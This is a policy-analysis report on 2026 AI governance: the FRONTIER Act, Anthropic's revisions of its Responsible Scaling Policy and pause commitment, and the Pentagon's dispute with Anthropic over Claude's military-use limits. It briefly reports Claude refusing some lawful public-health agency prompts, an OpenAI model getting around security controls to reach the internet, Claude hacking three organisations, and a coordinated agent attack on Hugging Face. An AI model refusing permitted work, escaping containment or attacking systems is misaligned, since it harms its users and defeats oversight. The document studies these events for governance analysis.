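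### The Democratic Congress and the FRONTIER Act

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. From January 2027 Democrats will run the committees, which can issue subpoenas without the President's agreement. The committees could demand the hidden testing framework or ask the six companies what they have done about the accord.

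The main bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. It would have fined developers up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July the two introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used.

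The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Biden's order contained nothing as strong. This power would address part of Anthropic's complaint about the June ban, because Congress would have specified what officials had to find before they acted. But the Secretary could choose never to use it, so how well it protected the public would depend on who held the office.

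State law is the hardest issue. As introduced, section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Critics of the June draft had argued that such a clause turns a national minimum into a maximum. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that switches to floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal minimum. The new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors with little human involvement.

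The rewrite strengthens the guardrail but makes the bill less certain to pass. Technology companies want a federal law largely because it would replace many state laws with one. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure rests on the group's own assumptions. Under a federal floor, companies would have to follow the new law and any stricter state laws, so they would have less reason to support it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

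### What could become law

Trump remains President until January 2029 and can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. They would need four Republican senators even to get most bills to a final vote in the Senate.

Chip restrictions have the best chance of becoming law. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding them to the defence bill. Trump would have to veto military funding plans to stop them, and Congress overrode his veto of a defence bill in his first term.

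Compulsory testing is less likely but still possible. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill that would require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems. Trump's officials considered compulsory reviews in the spring, and the accord does not rule out legislation. Trump might sign a law that made the accord's four steps mandatory, especially if it also overrode state laws, but many Democrats would not accept losing those state laws in exchange.

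The superintelligence ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September has almost no chance of passing while Trump is in office. The FRONTIER Act has a better chance, but the current bill expires with the old Congress in early January, so its supporters must reintroduce it and get it through committee in both chambers. Even if the bill passed unusually fast, its first duties would begin more than two years after Trump ended Biden's reporting system.

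## Anthropic's promise to pause, its removal and the 2026 delay

No federal statute requires AI developers to stop work on a model that they cannot make safe, but in September 2023 Anthropic promised to do so. The promise remained in its Responsible Scaling Policy for 889 days, until the company removed it on 24 February 2026. That autumn Anthropic delayed its next model, although no promise required it to.

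### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic built the policy on "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply stricter safeguards. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank because it did not yet know what more capable models would need.

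Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Their assessment appeared on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, but represents only their own views. They also point out a footnote under which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe.

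The policy did change what the company did. By its own account, Anthropic developed better classifiers, filters that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, because it needed to meet ASL-3. It introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and some other developers later built similar classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable safety frameworks within months of the 2023 policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic.

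Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the company change the policy without anyone else's permission. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but does not need the trust's consent. The company may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. It published version 3.0 that way, so the public had no notice that the promise to pause was about to end.

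### Looser rules before the rewrite

Version 2.0, released in October 2024, kept the promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but gave Anthropic more room to decide when the promise applied. The first version had required a sixfold safety margin between the models the company tested and the level of danger. In a review of its first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The new version dropped the margin. Anthropic argued that the science of testing could not support such precise figures, which may well be true, but the change brought the rule into line with what the company was already doing.

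Anthropic also downgraded one of its warning signs. Under the first version, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards automatically. From October 2024 it would trigger only more tests and faster preparation. Most importantly, the company widened the exception in the footnote so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The promise to pause therefore depended on what competitors did 16 months before Anthropic removed it, although few people outside the company seem to have understood this.

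Version 2.1, of March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company had built models at the level below. That commitment was supposed to fill in the blank levels. Version 2.2 followed in May, when ASL-3 came into use, and included the exemption described earlier for certain insiders. Anthropic reasoned that its main worry at this level was many people misusing an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from a theft.

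### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to AI R&D-4, the threshold in its old policy for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and too subjective. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, in the same week that the Pentagon gave it an ultimatum over its limits on military use.

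| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable. | It will delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. | Mostly repealed |
| Current (ASL-3) safeguards | Required | Required, whatever competitors do | Kept |
| Security against theft by powerful states | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry | Duty became a recommendation |
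| Threshold for automated AI research | A model that could replace an entry-level researcher, with a higher threshold above it | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Raised |
| Written case for safety at that threshold | Required | Recommended for the whole industry | Duty became a recommendation |
| Future safety work | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public roadmap of specific goals that are "not hard commitments" | More detailed, but not binding |
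| Reports | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models | Stronger duty |
| Outside review | Advice from outside experts | A published review of Risk Reports in a few cases | New, narrow duty |

The rewritten policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Its own plans include keeping the ASL-3 safeguards and monitoring its internal AI development more closely. The recommendations are much more ambitious and call on developers to make a "strong argument", for the most capable models, that neither a hostile state nor their own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

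The Risk Reports are the main improvement. In them, Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If it defends a decision partly by arguing that competitors' models are just as dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the trust must both approve any report that relies heavily on this argument. Anthropic can still go ahead with a model it considers dangerous, but it has to say so publicly.

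Outside review is compulsory only if a model meets the new threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out too much for readers to judge it. When version 3.0 came out, none of Anthropic's models required a review. The policy also remains legally voluntary. Anthropic complies with California's SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy would probably not by itself break that law.

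### When Anthropic will still delay

An appendix on competitors keeps part of the old promise. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model is already containing the risk, Anthropic will match them and delay if it needs time to do so. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, the company will make a "significant effort" to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

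An agreement like the promise to match careful competitors could have helped the two developers in the earlier launch example, who would both wait if they trusted each other. But the appendix requires no delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one where a promise to stop would be hardest to keep. OpenAI's safety framework also has a clause on competitors.

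Anthropic has revised the policy three times since, without restoring a duty to pause. In version 3.1, released in April 2026, it explained that the research threshold means doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. It also clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2, released later that month, let the trust request outside reviews and required Anthropic to brief it regularly. In version 3.3, released in May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons and changed how it updates its risk assessments of individual models between reports.

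### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic defended the rewrite by arguing that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one careful company stopped, it said, the others would carry on with weaker safeguards and set the pace for everyone. The careful company would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research and influence the industry. A pause could therefore leave the world worse off. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

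How well this works depends on the kind of danger. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one unguarded model, so if a competitor already offers one, a pause by Anthropic prevents little. Loss of control is different, because each powerful model adds its own risk. Suppose a competitor's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has an independent 5% chance. The combined risk is 14.5% if both go ahead and 10% if Anthropic stops. Going ahead would make the world safer only if Anthropic had enough influence to cut the competitor's risk nearly in half, from 10% to below about 5.3%.

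The claim that competitors would carry on during a pause is also doubtful. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company spreads to the rest, and it cites the spread of safety frameworks as proof. If competitors copy its safeguards, some might also copy a pause, or at least feel pressure to explain why they had not. A pause by a leading company could also slow the others by giving them less to catch up with. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

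A pause might not end a company's safety research either. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. A company that stopped training new models could keep studying and selling the ones it had. It would probably lose customers and researchers over time, so this argument is stronger for a pause of months than for one of years.

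Anthropic's strongest argument is that it might have been unable to end a pause. The company cites a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that defending a model's weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A developer that promised to wait for such security might wait indefinitely while others continued development. This justifies changing that particular requirement or limiting how long a pause could last, but not removing the duty to pause when the company could build the missing safeguard in a few months.

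### Why critics valued the promise

A promise to pause is valuable because it is supposed to hold when a company would rather go on; a company needs no promise to take precautions that are cheap or good for business. Critics of the rewrite therefore thought the promise should have started to constrain Anthropic just as expensive requirements approached. Williams and Freund argue that breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny, perhaps from regulators, and that an actual pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits a high risk and then justifies a release is unlikely to have the same effect.

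People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, described the biggest change as a move away from "implied" commitments to pause. Others say the original commitment was firmer. The footnote in the old text allowed an exception, but Williams and Freund think Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. This has damaged trust in the company's newer commitments.

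Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest change to a promise that the company would not keep. They add that the old policy encouraged Anthropic to deceive itself about whether a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could trigger huge costs. The long uncertainty over AI R&D-4 fits this worry, although it doesn't prove that Anthropic's judgement was biased.

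Williams and Freund compare three options: keeping the promise and pausing, keeping it and using the exception, or dropping it openly. Dropping it openly is clearly better than using the exception. But Anthropic could also have kept a smaller promise, such as a delay of up to three months whenever a required safeguard was not ready. That would have limited the advantage to competitors and still given outsiders a definite commitment to hold the company to. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on safety, or a board vote before it released models above a certain capability. They also warn that other companies may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

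### Slowing down without a promise

Anthropic was already holding back a model, Mythos, when it removed the promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, quotes an October post in which Amodei said the delay had lasted from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

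Amodei's essay of September 2026 called for the whole industry to slow down, 200 days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. His reasons were that AI was improving much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the dangers.

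Amodei proposed three steps. Frontier developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he preferred checkpoints to an open-ended pause, so that a model could advance only after it was shown to have specific safety properties. These checkpoints resemble the if-then design of 2023, except that they would apply to everyone.

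On 30 November Amodei announced what Anthropic was doing alone:

- It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as intended.
- It had put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better.
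- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Work on safety and security was exempt.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay to training. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

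### How much the delay cost

Anthropic delayed the training by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. However, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by the testing organisation METR that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it had at the old pace. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, so progress did not stop.

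Not all competitors slowed down. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) says Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but the article is hostile and a weak source for the exact number. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security controls to reach the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

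Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, at $106.45. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. The essay may not have caused the rise. Tech Trenches says that index funds had to buy the stock that day because a major index was adding it, and rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking at Anthropic had spread over the weekend. Still, the rise suggests that shareholders did not see a six-week delay as a serious loss. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new products to sell while it waited.

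Outsiders can't easily check the delay, because only Anthropic knew when it had planned to start. Tech Trenches reports that the company had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors in its share prospectus of 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus could lead to legal trouble, so the delay was probably real. If the report is correct, securities law gave the public better assurance about the pause than anything in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

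### What the delay says about the old promise

The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down without a binding promise, as it insisted in version 3.1. It also weakens the company's February argument against pausing alone. Anthropic stopped a major training run on its own while Google kept releasing models, and Amodei evidently did not think this made the world less safe. The argument may still be right about long pauses, but the company's conduct suggests that it can manage short ones.

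The 2026 delay doesn't show how Anthropic would behave if waiting were really expensive. The company had just raised a record sum, and it chose when to begin, how long to wait and what would count as enough progress. Under the old policy, a dangerous capability was supposed to trigger the pause, whether or not the timing suited the company. If managers had wanted to go ahead, employees could have pointed to the text. In January employees will be able to argue that the model isn't ready, but no rule defines "ready".

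Amodei offered one new assurance in November, writing that if Anthropic ever came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is broader than the old promise because it has no exception for competitors, but it depends entirely on what the company believes. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find out he was wrong. Embedded evaluators could help, because they might see evidence that managers had missed or preferred to ignore. According to thezvi, however, the evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

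### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei accepts that voluntary restraint is not enough, since a single company that ignored the danger could put everyone at risk. He wants Congress to regulate only developers at or near the frontier, on five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Developers would assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to report serious incidents.
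2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models. Regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
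5. **Safeguards that keep pace with capability.** Regulators could block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The last principle would turn Anthropic's 2023 promise into a legal duty for all its American competitors, and a regulator would decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Williams and Freund argued in March that a company which blames a collective action problem for its weaker commitments should push harder for regulation. Amodei has now done that in some detail, though Diario TI notes that he suggests no specific capability thresholds. He also favours floor preemption in most areas, and he opposes shielding companies from lawsuits merely because they comply with the federal minimum.

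The speed limit is the most demanding proposal. It would impose a wait four to six times as long as the one Anthropic is trying out, giving people time to study a model before it helps to build another. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction under control. But developers would need to separate safety research, which is exempt, from work that makes models more capable, and the same experiment can serve both purposes. Unless a regulator decided which work was exempt, the companies would decide for themselves.

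None of this would bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes combining the law with tighter controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of data centres, so that American companies could slow down without losing their lead. That would need steadier export controls than those of 2025 and 2026. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects in the Freedom Bunker article that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. Anthropic has reason to take this seriously after the export order of June 2026. Amodei does ask for clear procedures before regulators block a model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

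## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon's demand to drop them

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic removed its promise to pause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop two other guardrails. These barred the US military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to exclude it from federal and defence work. By late November, Anthropic's terms still included both limits, but the Pentagon said it no longer used Claude for war-related work.

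### The 2025 contracts and the two refused uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Google and other AI companies had similar contracts.

Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the military terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But they had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means weapons that choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

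Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or alter or switch off a model the military had installed. For two years the government did not treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, a Pentagon security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then cleared it for Top Secret work.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

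The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two of them. From December, Amodei exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, which left Michael less room to compromise.

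Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By the account of Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. Alternatively, he could use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting duty, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to lose.

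Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

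Michael completed a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude from military systems.

### One label, two laws

A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might compromise sensitive computer systems. Officials had mainly associated the label with foreign adversaries. Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

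| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
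| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Struck down | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

### The California ruling

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. Lin (2026) said the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully change supplier. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims.

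Lin's central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. The Justice Department argued that the designation resulted from the company's refusal to accept contract terms, not its views on AI safety, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). But Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that nobody had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic until the dispute became public. Because she found that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without that motive, and she held that it had failed to do so.

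The security case against Anthropic also shrank during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that the company might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they use it, and Lin found no explanation of why those tests would miss the problem.

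Lin also found procedural faults. Hegseth had to conclude that no milder measure was reasonably available, but officials left no record of considering any. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the designation. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes Lin's view that the company could have "readily dispelled" a basic misunderstanding about its technology.

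Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, but Lin still stopped agencies from carrying out his order because she considered it part of the retaliation. The government had appealed her March injunction, but both sides agreed to suspend that appeal until the Washington court ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, an October summary for contractors, reports no further action in the California case after her permanent injunction.

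### The Washington ruling

Anthropic did worse in the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation during the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation. Their decision depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority held that this training manipulated the product's design and operation. They read the law as concerning what a supplier does to a product, so an honest motive is no defence.

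The difference in wording explains much, but not all, of the disagreement between the courts. They also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, though they considered largely the same events. The third appeal judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

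On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The argument may be overstated, because officials must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security. But the worry is reasonable, since a drone maker whose software blocks flights near airports has also limited a function that the military might want.

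On 18 November the government urged the court to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a ruling that could affect any supplier who restricts a product. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

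### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters choose the President and Congress, who set the law and direct the armed forces, while a supplier answers to its owners. If every supplier added its own conditions, commanders would have to follow dozens of private rules that no elected official had approved. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Anthropic denied it, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond its usage limits. However, Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to a limit, and a commander under attack can't be expected to wait for a supplier's approval.

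Officials also had the practical concern that a model can refuse a lawful task because of its training, even if no contract forbids the task. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody accused it of sabotage, but a refusal in combat could get people killed. At the May hearing Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Competitors' models carry the same risk, though, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

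These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but they do much less to justify punishing the company. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to switch suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. The best defence of excluding Claude from contractors' work came from Michael on 20 November, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He argued that the military's suppliers build weapons, so a tool that they may not use for weapons is a risk to the supply chain. But a weapons maker could use another model for that work and keep Claude for its payroll. Michael also said that Anthropic forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, restrictions far broader than the two limits described in the California case.

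### Reliability and gaps in the law

Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It did not argue that such weapons must always be wrong. Language models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, which is more dangerous when nobody supervises them. A developer has tested its own model at length, so its warning deserves the weight an engineer gives to a crane maker's load limit. The argument would no longer hold if models became reliable enough, but the two sides would have to agree on how reliable that is.

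Anthropic's objection on surveillance was mainly legal. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law was not written to address. For example, an official may be free to read one person's public posts. No agency has the staff to read everyone's posts and profile each author, but an AI system could. If no law forbids such profiling, a contract for "all lawful uses" permits it. The Pentagon's principle that the law should set the limits is weakest here, because lawmakers may never have considered the question.

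Even so, Anthropic's limit is a poor substitute for a law, because it binds only one supplier and the public had no say in it. Congress could fix both problems by passing a law that applies to every company. Until it does, the only alternative to Anthropic's limit is no specific limit. A limit is the safer default for uses whose results are hard to undo, such as a mistaken killing or a national database of private lives, provided the military can use another supplier if it disagrees.

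### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use in January 2024. On 27 February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In a statement on 8 July, it said its Pentagon contracts excluded mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the company supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

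If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it had punished Anthropic for demanding. The wording may be weaker than it looks. A ban on using AI "to direct" autonomous weapons could still allow a model to recommend targets, and the limit on surveillance depends heavily on what counts as "mass" surveillance. Amodei told his staff on the day of the announcement that the agreement's safety layer was "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's customer. The terms may also have changed between February and July.

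Alternatively, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's public defence of them. This fits Lin's findings, especially the friendly email Michael sent the day after the designation. If so, a company can keep a use restriction more easily by negotiating quietly, but outsiders then can't tell how strong the restriction is.

### Contracts, courts and rivals

As far as anyone outside the military can tell, the Pentagon obeyed the contract clauses for about two years, though Anthropic could not check. Their main effect was that the Pentagon had to ask openly for permission it did not have, and Anthropic could refuse. Anthropic did not reverse its guardrail in the usual sense, since it neither changed nor reinterpreted the text, but the clauses stopped limiting the military once it gave up Anthropic's product.

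The courts did more to protect Anthropic than to protect its limits on military use. Lin's orders let civilian agencies keep using Claude and lifted Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. But neither court could make the Pentagon buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and the § 4713 designation still bars contractors from using the models in their work for the military.

Refusing the Pentagon's demand was expensive, but Anthropic could afford it. The company told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. More than 100 business customers told it they were worried about the designation. But the $81 billion from its stock market listing was about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. A smaller company that depended on military customers would probably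 have given in.

Rivals willing to accept military work without them did the most to weaken Anthropic's limits. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Google, which had dropped its own pledge on weapons a year earlier, reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose" in April. The Pentagon could therefore replace Claude with other AI, though it did not do so immediately. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

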